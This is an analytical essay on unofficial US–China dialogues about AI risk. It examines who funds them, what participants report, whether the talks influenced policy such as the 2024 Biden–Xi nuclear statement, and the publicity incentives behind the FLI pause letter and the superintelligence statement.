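It is unclear whether money is the field's main constraint. According to Founders Pledge's *2025 Impact Report Global Catastrophic Risks Fund*, donors gave the fund about $8.3 million in 2025. The fund paid out $1.7 million, including $930,000 for diplomacy, and still held almost $7.5 million in early December. Founders Pledge planned to spend most of that within the next few quarters and keep some in reserve for crises. But if good organisers or willing Chinese partners are scarce, another donation will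 achieve less than the small total funding suggests.

### How Founders Pledge expects talks to help

Christian Ruhl, who wrote the Founders Pledge report on Track II, complained that public discussions of its value were "often extremely fuzzy". People spoke of building trust or finding common ground without explaining how either would change what a government did. After interviewing organisers, participants and officials, he described seven theories of change:

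1. Experts exchange information, so each side is less likely to mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack. Ken Alibek, who defected from the Soviet biological weapons programme, recalled that its staff took American defensive research as evidence of a secret offensive effort.
2. Private experts do work for which diplomats lack the time or knowledge, such as drafting the details of an agreement. Ruhl calls this a "diplomatic subsidy".
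3. Participants become specialists whom governments can later hire.
4. The talks support official diplomacy. Officials can ask a participant to float an idea, and nobody is embarrassed if the other side rejects it.
5. Experts keep meeting while an unsympathetic president is in office, so the next administration does not have to start again.
6. Participants draw leaders' attention to a danger, through private briefings or joint public statements.
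7. In a crisis, people who already know each other can pass messages between governments.

Ruhl thought the strongest case for funding dialogue was that it could draw leaders' attention to a danger, although he found little in print about this. Foreign donors cannot easily pay for advocacy inside China, but they can pay for a meeting, after which an eminent Chinese scientist may take the argument to the leadership. A meeting costs about as much as ordinary advocacy in one country and might influence two. This is also the reason for funding dialogue that comes closest to supporting ambitious proposals, because the people who make them want leaders to take the same dangers seriously.

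The seven theories leave few circumstances in which a funder should stop, because the talks can support official diplomacy when relations are good and keep a channel open when they are bad. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track 2 Diplomacy*, Ruhl's summary for donors, does advise against funding dialogues with no connection to policymakers, and it rejects the idea that any discussion is useful whatever its subject. But Ruhl left open how many dialogues are enough and how a funder could make a multi-year grant depend on signs of success. A funder would need answers to both questions to know when to stop.

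### The harms and the evidence

One person told Ruhl that some dialogues were "stacked with collectors" from Chinese intelligence. Ruhl saw a possible benefit, since a spy may get a reassuring message to Beijing faster than a scholar could. Other harms have no such benefit. A participant might exaggerate what a country's AI can do and speed up the race the dialogue was meant to slow. Governments can also use unofficial contacts to influence opinion abroad, as the Soviet and East German security services did when they funded and infiltrated Western peace movements. A badly run dialogue can also interfere with official talks.

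The danger itself may come to look like a foreign idea in Beijing. Ruhl would therefore prefer donors from neutral countries, but none of the funders in the table is from one.

Ruhl wanted organisers to warn participants about spying, debrief them afterwards, demand evidence for surprising claims and keep their governments informed. He also suggested banning topics whose discussion might spread dangerous knowledge. These precautions deal mostly with leaks and lies. They would do little to stop modest talks from drifting towards binding limits, which is the harm R Street fears.

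Ruhl's best historical evidence was Pugwash. Two senior American officials, Jerome Wiesner and Glenn Seaborg, credited its scientists with a breakthrough in the test-ban talks, a proposal to replace human inspectors with sealed seismic detectors. The final treaty did not use the detectors. Ruhl still thought the evidence for Pugwash's influence on the talks was strong, but he was careful not to credit Pugwash with Kissinger's later opening to China.

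Ruhl gave less weight to statistics. A study by Tobias Böhmelt suggested that official mediation of conflicts works about 1.2 times as well when unofficial efforts accompany it, but Ruhl called this weak evidence because organisers may choose the easier disputes. He also declined to rely on psychological research in which contact between groups reduced prejudice, because rival states may have real conflicts of interest and changing a few people's minds may not change national policy. He based his view of Track II's value in a crisis mainly on the account of a former US defence official, who told him that in 2020 the Pentagon had learned partly through unofficial talks that China feared an American attack.

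Ruhl concluded that he had only partly validated his theories. Founders Pledge did consider why governments refuse to cooperate. Its separate *Great power competition and transformative technologies report* called tractability (whether anyone can make progress on the problem) "the biggest concern", because states have strong incentives to compete.

### Why failure barely changes the sum

A funder can accept all of these doubts and still make the grant, because the possible benefit is so large. In Founders Pledge's *Reducing global catastrophic risks*, the investor Erik Byrenius compares his giving to venture investing, in which a few successes pay for many failures.

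Suppose a hypothetical $200,000 grant, enough for about one session of dialogue, raises the chance of an agreement worth $1 trillion to the world by one in 100,000. The expected benefit is $1 trillion divided by 100,000, or $10 million, 50 times the cost. If the grant raises the chance by only one in 10 million, the expected benefit is $100,000, half the cost. The grant breaks even at one in five million.

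A funder learns almost nothing from failed grants about which of these chances is right. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the talks are promising (one chance in 100,000 per grant) or nearly hopeless (one in 10 million), and she makes 20 grants without getting an agreement. She should have expected 20 failures either way, so her confidence that the talks are promising falls only from 50% to 49.995%. She would need about 70,000 failures, at a cost of $14 billion, to bring it down to one third. After the first 20, each new grant still appears to return about 25 times its cost, the average of 50 times if the talks are promising and half if they are nearly hopeless.

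This reasoning is sound if the funder honestly estimated the small chance in advance. People do not cancel their fire insurance because the house didn't burn down last year. The reasoning is flawed if the funder began with high hopes and lowered the estimate only to protect the conclusion. A funder might at first consider it equally likely that an agreement has a 20% chance each year or no chance at all. After five years without an agreement, that funder should be only about 25% confident in the 20% view.

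The calculation also leaves out possible harm. If the grant adds an equal chance of a $1 trillion loss, for example by convincing Beijing that AI safety is an American trick, its expected benefit is zero. Nobody has measured either chance, so a funder who assumes one in 100,000 rather than one in 10 million is in effect deciding whether to make the grant by choosing that number.

Funders can learn faster by looking for smaller results that should come more often. Suppose promising talks lead an official to change a position after one session in three, and nearly hopeless talks do so after one in ten. If ten sessions pass without a change, the funder's confidence that the talks are promising should fall from 50% to about 5%, and the expected return from 25 times the cost to less than three times. After fifteen sessions without one, the grant would barely break even. This works only if someone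 other than the organisers checks whether officials changed their positions.

Funders of work on extreme AI risks may find this kind of checking especially hard. In *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, Campos and Schiff observe that some dangers may appear only in the future, which limits what anyone can learn about which strategies work. They also describe a culture that prefers systematic, quantitative reasoning. A donor who helped prevent a catastrophe might never know it, whereas venture investors eventually find out which companies made money.

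### Whether the money drives ambitious proposals

Most grants for dialogue fund modest work. None of the ten grants that Founders Pledge's fund made in 2025 paid anyone to draft a treaty or campaign for one. The closest was a $100,000 grant to add advanced AI to a course for arms control negotiators. The planned talks on superintelligence have an alarming subject but are still only talks. IDAIS is harder to classify because its scientists also publish joint appeals.

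The recipients' own proposals are mostly modest too, and few demand a treaty. IAPS, which received the largest grants in the table, published Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*. The paper proposes regular talks with a narrow scope and uses the US–China maritime safety talks set up in 1998 as one of its models. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, which received money for talks on frontier AI, rejected a grand bargain. Brookings, another recipient, published the July plan that kept arms control off the agenda.

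Tallinn's giving fits the charge better. Two of the six ambitious proposals compared earlier came from MIRI and the AI Futures Project, and his 2025 round recommended $3.6 million for these organizations. Founders Pledge's fund gave US–China AI dialogues $390,000 that year, about a ninth as much. Effective-altruist money as a whole therefore supports ambitious work as well as modest work.

But MIRI's fear of superintelligence predates this grant. Campos and Schiff date it to 2005, when MIRI had a small group of private donors. The investor Peter Thiel, once its lead donor, has since become a harsh critic of AI safety campaigners. MIRI now asks for much more than it did when he supported it, the opposite of what one would expect if its requests followed its donors' views. Tallinn also has a reason not to want MIRI to succeed, because he was an early investor in Anthropic, whose frontier work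 the MIRI draft would halt.

Several other records show activity before dedicated funding. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) dates the dialogue with Brookings to October 2019, years before the recent wave of proposals. *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* places the first IDAIS meeting, in Oxford, before its organisers founded the Safe AI Forum. The organisers worked with FAR.AI, a research organisation that itself depends on donors, so this meeting is only weak evidence that the ideas preceded the funding.

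The ambitious proposals from OpenAI and Amodei did not depend on grants. Guerreschi, who runs the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, is trying to reach about a dozen people who could persuade Trump to seek a US–China treaty. He calls the coalition "seed-stage" and its work critically neglected. Fundraisers often say this, but if there were a lot of money for treaty campaigns, some of it should have reached a group whose name makes its purpose so clear.

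Grants probably explain why some ambitious proposals persist better than they explain what the proposals contain. General support grants let MIRI's staff spend months on a full treaty text, publish it even when no government wants it, and return to the subject the next year. Without salaries, people with the same beliefs might have written only one essay.

Funding may also make agreement among these groups look more impressive than it is. Two of the six evaluators on the main track of Tallinn's 2025 round, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. Their role shows how small the circle is, though the figures do not suggest that they steered money to MIRI. Their track recommended only $46,000 for it, and a separate track of three evaluators recommended the other $1.56 million. In 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund began to list Moskovitz beside Tallinn as a funder, so two of the field's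 biggest donors now share a grant round.

### Security think tanks and their funders

The same test applies to researchers who favour competition with China. CNAS, which urged the United States to extend its lead, receives money from defence companies and the US government. That advice would suit donors who sell weapons. But Lamberth and Scharre, who proposed early steps towards arms control for military AI, also worked there. RAND does much of its research under contract to US government agencies, including the armed forces, and has explored sharing AI security methods with China.

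The two groups of funders overlap. In Tallinn's 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $1 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center. Founders Pledge gave CNAS $250,000 for talks on AI between experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, with export controls on the agenda. Founders Pledge also gave $400,000 for a project on ending nuclear wars that involved the American Enterprise Institute, which opposed the proposed ban on superintelligence in the same year.

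These grants funded particular projects and do not seem to have changed the institutions' general views. A think tank with dozens of funders can risk disappointing one of them. MIRI has fewer alternative funders, so a donor's departure could hurt it more, although it survived losing Thiel.

It is harder to test whether defence money comes before hawkish advice, because think tanks often report such donations in broad ranges and do not say which report each one paid for. Donors in both camps may also choose researchers who already agree with them. A government agency that commissions a study can decide whether to use it, though it may prefer advice that supports its existing policy. Private funders of US–China talks cannot see what happens inside either government, so they depend heavily on what the participants tell them.

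## What Track II participants report, and what their dialogues changed

Unofficial talks are private, so outsiders learn about them mainly from participants. Participants may describe a meeting accurately but misjudge its influence, because few of them see how governments reach decisions. Dated documents are more useful because anyone can compare them with what the governments did next.

### How a dialogue runs

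The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue grew out of a conference in Beijing in July 2019. Xiao told a Brookings webinar in January 2025 that the Americans then approached the chair of her centre, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The two teams first met in October 2019 and have since met mostly in third countries, and online during the pandemic. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, had been the Pentagon's policy chief under Biden. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists 17 members of the Chinese team by name. Most are academics and two are retired senior colonels. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified".

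For the first few years, neither side published anything about the talks. Chris Meserole, who helped start them, said this made the conversation less pressured, and that dinners built personal trust. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how it thought AI systems could fail. Meserole thought these memos were among the teams' most useful work, because a government that believes its rival is ignoring the dangers has a reason to cut corners on safety too.

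Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, wrote war games for the dialogue in which an AI accident threatened to start a war between unnamed countries. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese sometimes played on the same side. Schneider acknowledged that she had designed the games to highlight dangers the countries share, and that a designer could as easily write games about competition. The players' agreement that nobody wants an accidental war is therefore unsurprising, though she said the games also exposed misunderstandings.

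The teams published their joint glossary in August 2024. The Chinese had proposed 64 terms and the Americans 42, and according to Tsinghua CISS, the two sides jointly interpreted 25. For the first six, they compared definitions that each government's agencies had already published, so neither side had to make concessions.

A second dialogue took place in Thailand in May 2024, the same week as the official talks in Geneva. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* reports that its American members met Pentagon officials beforehand and planned to report back to them. One former senior official said that people like him could "basically debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, and hoped that the Chinese participants did the same. The group wanted standards for testing military AI, including accident investigations that the other side would believe. In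 an earlier game, the players had realised that if an AI weapon killed a foreign pilot by mistake, nobody would accept it was a mistake.

Both dialogues deal with military uses of AI, and their published work does not ask for limits on frontier AI. Some Chinese members also doubted the premise of such limits. Lu Chuanying, a cybersecurity scholar from Shanghai, said at the 2025 webinar that current methods would not lead to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches human thinking in all areas. Xiao said Chinese experts were fiercely divided on the question.

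### The scientists' red lines

The scientists who meet through IDAIS make much more ambitious requests, and each meeting ends with a signed public statement. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* lists meetings in Oxford in 2023, Beijing and Venice in 2024, and Shanghai in July 2025. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, who won the Turing Award (computing's highest honour), signed the first three statements. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, signed those from Beijing and Venice.

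In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines for AI. Developers should not build systems that can copy or improve themselves without human approval, seek power, deceive their creators, help people make weapons of mass destruction, or carry out serious cyberattacks on their own. Six months later in Venice, the scientists proposed ways to enforce these red lines. Their statement, reprinted in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, called for requiring developers to show their own governments that their systems will not cross them. An international body would coordinate the national authorities, and countries could refuse market access to anyone who ignored the common standards.

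The scientists had repeated an unmet request in improved form, as people do when they are preparing for a later opportunity. The Venice statement also called for incident reporting, two years before American officials announced plans for a channel with Beijing. Governments could have found that idea in many other fields, including aviation and nuclear power, so the order of events is weak evidence that the statement influenced them. Neither government has adopted the red lines.

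### Three consensus agreements compared

The National Committee on US–China Relations, a non-profit in New York, runs a broader dialogue on the digital economy with the China-U.S. Green Fund. Dennis Blair, a retired admiral and former US director of national intelligence, leads the Americans. The delegates end each meeting with a "consensus agreement" addressed to both governments. When only one delegation supports a point, they attribute it to that delegation. In the committee's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2023), for example, the Americans alone asked China to stop preventing foreign businesspeople from leaving the country.

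The table compares the delegates' requests on AI in that agreement with those in the National Committee's October 2024 and October 2025 agreements. It includes related requests from the sections on chips. The Bletchley process is the series of AI safety summits that began in Britain in November 2023.

| Subject | December 2023 | October 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official talks | Start before May 2024; add a Track 1.5 process | Continue and cover more topics | Start talks on AI safety and security |
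| Shared terms | Write a glossary | No request | Find common ground on the concepts of AI safety and security |
| Testing | Agree on how to review models | Companies test models with the network of AI safety institutes | Make each side's testing methods compatible |
| Company conduct | Code of conduct | Voluntary commitments from Chinese companies | No request |
| Watermarks on AI output | Share standards | Share best practice | No request |
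| Global rules | Keep in step with the Bletchley process | Join it fully; China considers a safety institute | Support it; promote red lines |
| Health and climate | Develop AI together | Joint research | Joint research |
| Data | Agree which data may cross borders | Share ways of labelling training data | Talks on data quality, copyright and synthetic data |
| Advanced chips | No export restrictions on security grounds | Relax controls for civilian use, with checks | Permits for uses without security implications |
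| Cyberattacks | No request | No malware in critical infrastructure | No attacks on infrastructure or AI data centres |
| Loss of control | No request | No request | High-level dialogue among leading labs and safety experts |

Every set of proposals includes official talks, testing, the Bletchley process, joint work on health and climate, and a request about chips. The chip request became smaller. In 2023 the delegates wanted no security-based restrictions on AI chips. By 2025 they agreed that American restrictions would probably continue and asked for permits for harmless uses, which suggests they had learned from being refused.

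The delegates first made the requests about loss of control and red lines, the closest they came to an ambitious proposal, in 2025. They gave the speed of AI progress, especially in AI agents, as their reason. But three specialists in AI policy, Xiao, Liang Zheng and Gong Ke, had also joined the Chinese delegation. Five Americans and four Chinese attended all three meetings, so the newcomers may have influenced the requests as much as the technology did.

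None of the agreements reports what happened to the previous recommendations. The 2024 and 2025 agreements both open with a review of what the two governments had recently done to each other's companies. Only the 2024 agreement explicitly refers back to earlier recommendations. In it, the delegates repeated a request, "as recommended in previous Consensus Agreements", that both governments define their national security restrictions, but did not say whether either government had replied.

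Track II participants had some results to report. The Geneva talks took place in May 2024, a week before the date the delegates had wanted, although Biden and Xi had agreed to hold talks before the delegates met. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams published a glossary. China set up its counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes in early 2025. The delegates mentioned neither the glossary nor the institute in their next agreement. In October 2024 they advised the governments to "continue the current" official talks, which had been held only once and were not held again under Biden.

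Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported in September that the two governments had agreed to keep talking about AI safety, as the 2025 delegates had wanted. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, noted that the presidents' summit that week ended without a formal AI agreement. American officials announced plans for an incident channel, which the delegates had not requested in any of the three years.

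In 2024 the delegates explained official inaction by writing that experts can reach agreements that officials "under short-term political pressure" cannot, and they repeated this almost word for word in 2025. People who explain inaction this way will tend to recommend more dialogue. In 2025 the delegates asked the governments to preserve or increase the number of Track II dialogues, which they called "even more indispensable". They had a point, since no official talks on AI were under way, but people who have attended the same dialogue for years are not the best judges of its value.

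### Access and independence

In 2000, Herman Kraft described an "autonomy dilemma" among Southeast Asian think tanks that ran Track II meetings. Officials listened to the think tanks because of their close ties to government, but those ties made it hard for them to propose anything officials disliked. If Kraft is right, the dialogues best placed to bring officials a proposal for a cap on AI will be the least willing to make one. The AI dialogues roughly fit this pattern, as former officials have made modest requests and scientists have made ambitious ones.

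Peter Jones, a former Canadian official who has organised such dialogues, wrote in a 2015 book about "transfer", the step at which an idea from the meeting reaches someone who can act on it. Participants may brief officials, become officials themselves or publish their ideas. The American routes are fairly visible, because Kahl and others have moved between government and research. Americans know much less about the Chinese routes, which explains why the participant in the Thailand talks could only hope that his counterparts also briefed their government.

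Participants benefit from Track II dialogues whether or not the dialogues change policy. American members get meetings at the Pentagon and a working knowledge of Chinese views, and both sides keep their contacts when a government changes. Edelman and Xiao appeared on stage at a UN conference in Geneva in 2026 because of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

The dialogues also attract people who believe in talking. Xiao said hers had survived because both teams thought the subject extremely important and believed the two countries had to discuss it. Someone who thought such talks useless would be unlikely to attend them for five years. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the Pentagon's AI centre and joined the Thailand talks, told DefenseScoop he could be cynical but "we ought to try". Participants' agreement that dialogue is worthwhile is therefore weak evidence that it is.

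Some participants also describe the limits of these dialogues. Xiao said that tension between the governments had limited progress and that new sanctions made meetings harder. On a Brookings podcast in July 2026, Edelman said that Track II could never claim better access than official talks and could only hope to contribute better ideas. His colleague Ryan Hass recalled rounds that seemed to make no progress at all.

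Worries about secrecy may push some dialogues towards more ambitious proposals. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, looked for subjects that experts could discuss without helping a rival to build more dangerous AI or revealing what their own country can do. Technical safety work can be awkward to discuss, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to an army. Their lower-risk subjects included red lines and an institution like the IAEA, which people can discuss without explaining how any model works. Caution therefore makes treaties a comfortable subject, though not the only one, since the list also included modest subjects such as lessons from testing.

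### Fifteen years of nuclear talks

The closest long-running comparison is a Track 1.5 dialogue on nuclear weapons. Between 2004 and 2019, American and Chinese scholars, officers and officials met 22 times, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. The meetings cost the Pentagon about $5 million. In *Taking Stock* (2020), Brad Roberts judged the process a success that exceeded expectations. He had attended most of the meetings and briefly helped to organise them, so this is a participant's view. He admitted that the organisers had begun without clear objectives, which makes success hard to measure.

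The two sides came to understand each other better. Yao Yunzhu, a retired Chinese major general, wrote in the same volume that the Americans eventually stopped questioning whether China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first was genuine, though they still doubted that it would hold in extreme circumstances. In 2008 the Americans heard Chinese experts argue among themselves about whether to keep the promise.

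The talks had much less effect on policy. By 2009 the participants had compiled a long list of misperceptions, but then found that leaders showed little interest in correcting them. Chinese experts later appeared unanimous in advising Beijing to accept an American invitation to official talks, but the Communist Party refused. Roberts also criticised Washington for not adjusting its reassurances to China after learning why the Chinese did not believe them. One exchange may have done harm. The Americans complained that China kept nuclear and conventional missiles in the same places, and the Chinese replied that American concern made them more confident that the practice was right.

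Chinese participants also challenged the theory behind much of Track II, which the Americans defended, that cooperation at the working level builds confidence that spreads upwards. They thought confidence had to start with the leaders, and cited an exchange between nuclear laboratories in the 1990s that ended in American accusations of spying and left relations worse. If they were right, unofficial AI talks can prepare the details of an agreement that leaders already want, but are unlikely to persuade leaders to seek one.

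Parts of the dialogue became repetitive, partly because newcomers needed to catch up. Fewer senior Chinese officers came, and some Chinese participants had trouble getting visas or faced harassment at American airports. The Pentagon then stopped funding the dialogue, to follow through on its warning that it would not accept unofficial talks as a permanent substitute for official ones. The Chinese side replied that an unrealistic hope for official talks had got in the way of a dialogue that was useful in itself.

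What the Americans had learned also went out of date. Chinese experts had told them that China would improve its nuclear forces without greatly enlarging them, but by 2020 Roberts was asking whether this was still true. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Winter 2026 Bulletin* (2026) puts China's arsenal at an estimated 600 warheads, on course for 1,000 by 2030, and recommends Track II dialogue as one way to reduce the danger. *Track 1.5/2 Security Dialogues with China* (Wheeler 2014) had already concluded that Americans should continue such talks but not expect too much from them. Specialists' advice thus changed little after the main dialogue ended without achieving its sponsor's most important goal. This may be reasonable, because a bigger arsenal makes misunderstanding more dangerous.

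Participants in the AI dialogues can at least point to official talks in 2024 and a new official process in 2026, but they should be careful about claiming these as successes. Roberts counted three occasions, in 1991, 1996 and 2006, when a high-level agreement to discuss nuclear weapons failed to produce a lasting official dialogue.

### Who deserves credit for the nuclear statement

An anonymous participant in the Thailand talks claimed that, without Track II, AI probably would not have been among the results of the Biden–Xi summit in November 2023. The claim is hard to check, and by then AI was difficult for any government to overlook. ChatGPT had been out for a year, and both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks earlier.

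The best candidate for a Track II success came a year later, on 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nover, in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, called this a "big victory" for Biden, and Tsinghua CISS later wrote that it drew a clear red line.

The Brookings–Tsinghua teams had agreed before the presidents did that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, as Hass and Kahl reported in a Brookings commentary in early 2024, before the Geneva talks. Two months after Lima, Kahl told the webinar that the participants were "proud to say" the presidents had endorsed this principle, but he stopped short of saying that the dialogue had caused the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, who helps fund the dialogue, went further and attributed the progress to the glossary. The dates don't support his claim,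 because the teams had agreed on the principle before they published the glossary.

If the Track II dialogue made a difference, it was probably in Beijing, because Washington did not need it to come up with the idea. In 2022 the Pentagon's review of nuclear policy had already promised to keep a human involved in any decision to use nuclear weapons, and Britain and France joined the United States in a similar pledge that year. The Washington Times (2023) reported that members of Congress from both parties wanted to write the rule into law. Before the 2023 summit, the China specialist Bonnie Glaser told Breaking Defense that the White House was interested in discussing limits on AI in nuclear command with China. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly invited China and Russia to make the same pledge.

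Some experts thought Beijing would need little persuading. Joe Wang, a former White House official, told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, disputed this in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). In the version Arab News published, he wrote that China is inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk and that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies. Sullivan has an interest in making his achievement look difficult, but Russia's opposition suggests that the statement was diplomatically difficult for Beijing.

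MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for Brookings, gave both sets of negotiators less credit. They thought each government had acted for its own reasons and had negotiated only the timing and setting. They offered no evidence from inside either government, and the example suited their argument that the new AI dialogue should not involve bargaining. Still, their account fits what is known of American policy, which did not depend on China's. Sandia National Laboratories had credited official diplomacy, listing the statement as the most significant outcome of the process that began in Geneva.

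These accounts can be reconciled, because a government can have its own reasons for a policy and still hesitate to announce it beside a rival. American officials might have learned from the dialogue which wording Chinese experts would accept, and Chinese officials might have learned that the wording was not a trap. That would be a useful but small contribution. Confirming it would require knowing what changed in Beijing between Geneva in May and Lima in November, and Kahl named no Chinese official who had taken the idea from the dialogue.

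The statement is a poor precedent for an ambitious proposal, even if the dialogue deserves full credit for it. It came with no inspections and did not limit either side's AI development. At most, the participants helped two governments announce a restraint that required little of them, whereas a cap on frontier training would require both to give up something they want.

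## Publicity and the incentives of think tanks and campaigns

The Brookings–Tsinghua teams met for years without publishing anything, but few think tanks or campaigns could keep all their work private, because journalists, donors and recruits have to hear of an organisation before they can support it. A bold demand makes headlines more easily than a modest one, especially around a summit, and the organisation keeps the press coverage even if both governments ignore the demand. Organisations that depend on attention therefore have a reason to make bold demands and to repeat them.

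### What think tanks gain from attention

Brookings used to avoid the press. In 1973, its president disapproved when public television invited one of its fellows to discuss the Watergate hearings. CJR's *Received wisdom* (2014), a review of the sociologist Thomas Medvetz's book *Think Tanks in America*, recounts how newer rivals such as the Heritage Foundation courted the public and attracted more corporate money. Brookings then hired a full-time publicist, told its researchers to write for newspapers and invited journalists to weekly lectures.

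Medvetz (2006) found that think tanks compete with one another for funding and press coverage. *Hybrid intellectuals*, an early draft of the research in his later book, drew on the careers of 1,011 experts at 22 think tanks, on 15 archival collections and on 45 interviews. In the book, he argued that coverage gives donors visible evidence of influence, but that chasing it makes a think tank look less independent. This explains why think tanks want coverage, but it doesn't show that wanting coverage makes their proposals to governments more ambitious.

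*Think Tanks by the Numbers*, by the political scientist Donald Abelson, reports that think tank directors claim enormous influence when they speak to donors, and point to press citations, downloads and appearances before legislative committees. Those figures count what a think tank produces, which may have little to do with what governments decide. One director privately told Abelson, who studied think tanks in the United States and Canada, that measuring influence was "virtually impossible". Abelson told the University of Western Ontario that public visibility "does not translate into influence", though he found that some think tanks had played an important role in policy.

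Even researchers who want better measures of think tank performance end up counting public attention. In *Measuring Think Tank Performance*, Clark and Roodman (2013) accepted that influence is inherently hard to measure and instead built an index of public profile, based on citations in the press, newer media and academic work. That index gives a think tank no credit for privately persuading an official.

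The argument that best fits the AI campaigns comes from *The Ideas Industry* (2017) by Daniel Drezner, a professor of international politics. He distinguished "thought leaders", who promote one big idea, from "public intellectuals", who criticise other people's ideas. In Tufts Now's *Pundits for Hire* (2017), he said that distrust of experts, political polarisation and rich donors had all strengthened the thought leaders, so that stupid ideas no longer die. A campaign against superintelligence promotes one big idea and often has a rich donor. But HistPhil's *Political Scientists and Philanthropy* (2017) criticised the book for offering little data and relying heavily on Drezner's own survey of opinion leaders.

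Drezner also reported an opposing incentive in *Five things I now think I think about think tanks* (2015). After a conference of think-tank staff, he wrote that large think tanks were biased against innovative ideas, mostly because analysts avoid proposals that could hurt their careers later. An analyst who hopes for a government job has more to lose from proposing an unrealistic treaty than a campaigner does. These career incentives could explain why researchers at Brookings and the Carnegie Endowment made modest proposals while MIRI made an ambitious one, but so could a difference in how much they fear superintelligence.

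### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute calls itself the world's oldest and largest AI think tank, though it is better known for its open letters. Its *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter, which does not mention China, called for the pause to be verifiable and include "all key actors", and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly.

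Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories at the open letter's launch, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later reached 31,810. Within days of the launch, the Future of Life Institute reported "intense media coverage" in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). The Institute also admitted that someone had maliciously added false names before the launch.

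According to the same document, the organisers' "central hope" was that the competing companies would pause and coordinate, and the letter could help channel political will. Six months later, the institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted people to feel safe discussing whether to slow down. Both statements may be true, since people sometimes hope for things they don't expect. But a campaign that only wants to start a conversation succeeds as soon as newspapers cover it, so an organisation whose actual request has failed benefits from being judged by that standard.

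No lab paused, but the US Senate held hearings on AI, and Tegmark credited the letter with making politicians comfortable asking questions. The letter probably helped, although ChatGPT and GPT-4 had already made AI hard for politicians to ignore.

The interviewer, Reed Albergotti, brought up China. Tegmark called the US–China problem "overhyped" and said lobbyists used it to derail regulation. He thought the Chinese Communist Party would restrain its own companies because it feared that one of them would build a superintelligence and overthrow it. He said each government should first control its own developers, and then the two could talk as Washington and Moscow had. He thus saw an agreement as a later step, and the letter did not propose one. The institute had assured readers that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, but by late 2025 Scher and colleagues guessed that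 the nearest Chinese company would need about that long.

### The 2025 statement on superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. The statement included nothing about who should impose the prohibition or how to enforce it.

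That vagueness probably helped the statement attract signatories as politically distant as Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Signatories didn't agree on whether it was a ban. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and that it only called for adequate safety measures.

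The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* reported that almost 65,000 people had signed by the end of the month. The count had passed 134,000 by August 2026, about four times the total for the 2023 letter. The newsletter also listed coverage by the Associated Press, Fox, CNBC, CBS, the Guardian and the Washington Post. Abelson says directors show donors numbers like these.

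The statement calling for a ban on superintelligence again did not mention China. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* described it as "squarely aimed at tech giants" such as Google, OpenAI and Meta. Others connected it to the US–China rivalry. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* quotes the technology critic Tristan Harris, a signatory, as hoping that the leaders of both countries were listening. Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* mentioned US–China competition in reporting that two Chinese scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin, had signed. A month later, Scher and colleagues proposed making the prohibition a treaty led by Washington and Beijing.

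The institute cared about the subject, since the same newsletter advertised doctoral fellowships in US–China AI governance. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, eight days after the launch, so an organisation looking for publicity from the summit could have addressed the two leaders by name.

No government has adopted the prohibition. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported, and employees of the leading companies published their letter on pacing. The proposal and the letter show that the idea of slowing down was spreading, but not that the statement was the cause.

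### What the polls measure

The institute released its own poll alongside the statement. It found that 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the existing lack of regulation. Tegmark told the press that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This overstates the result, because the 95% could include people with no opinion and people who would accept a race with some rules.

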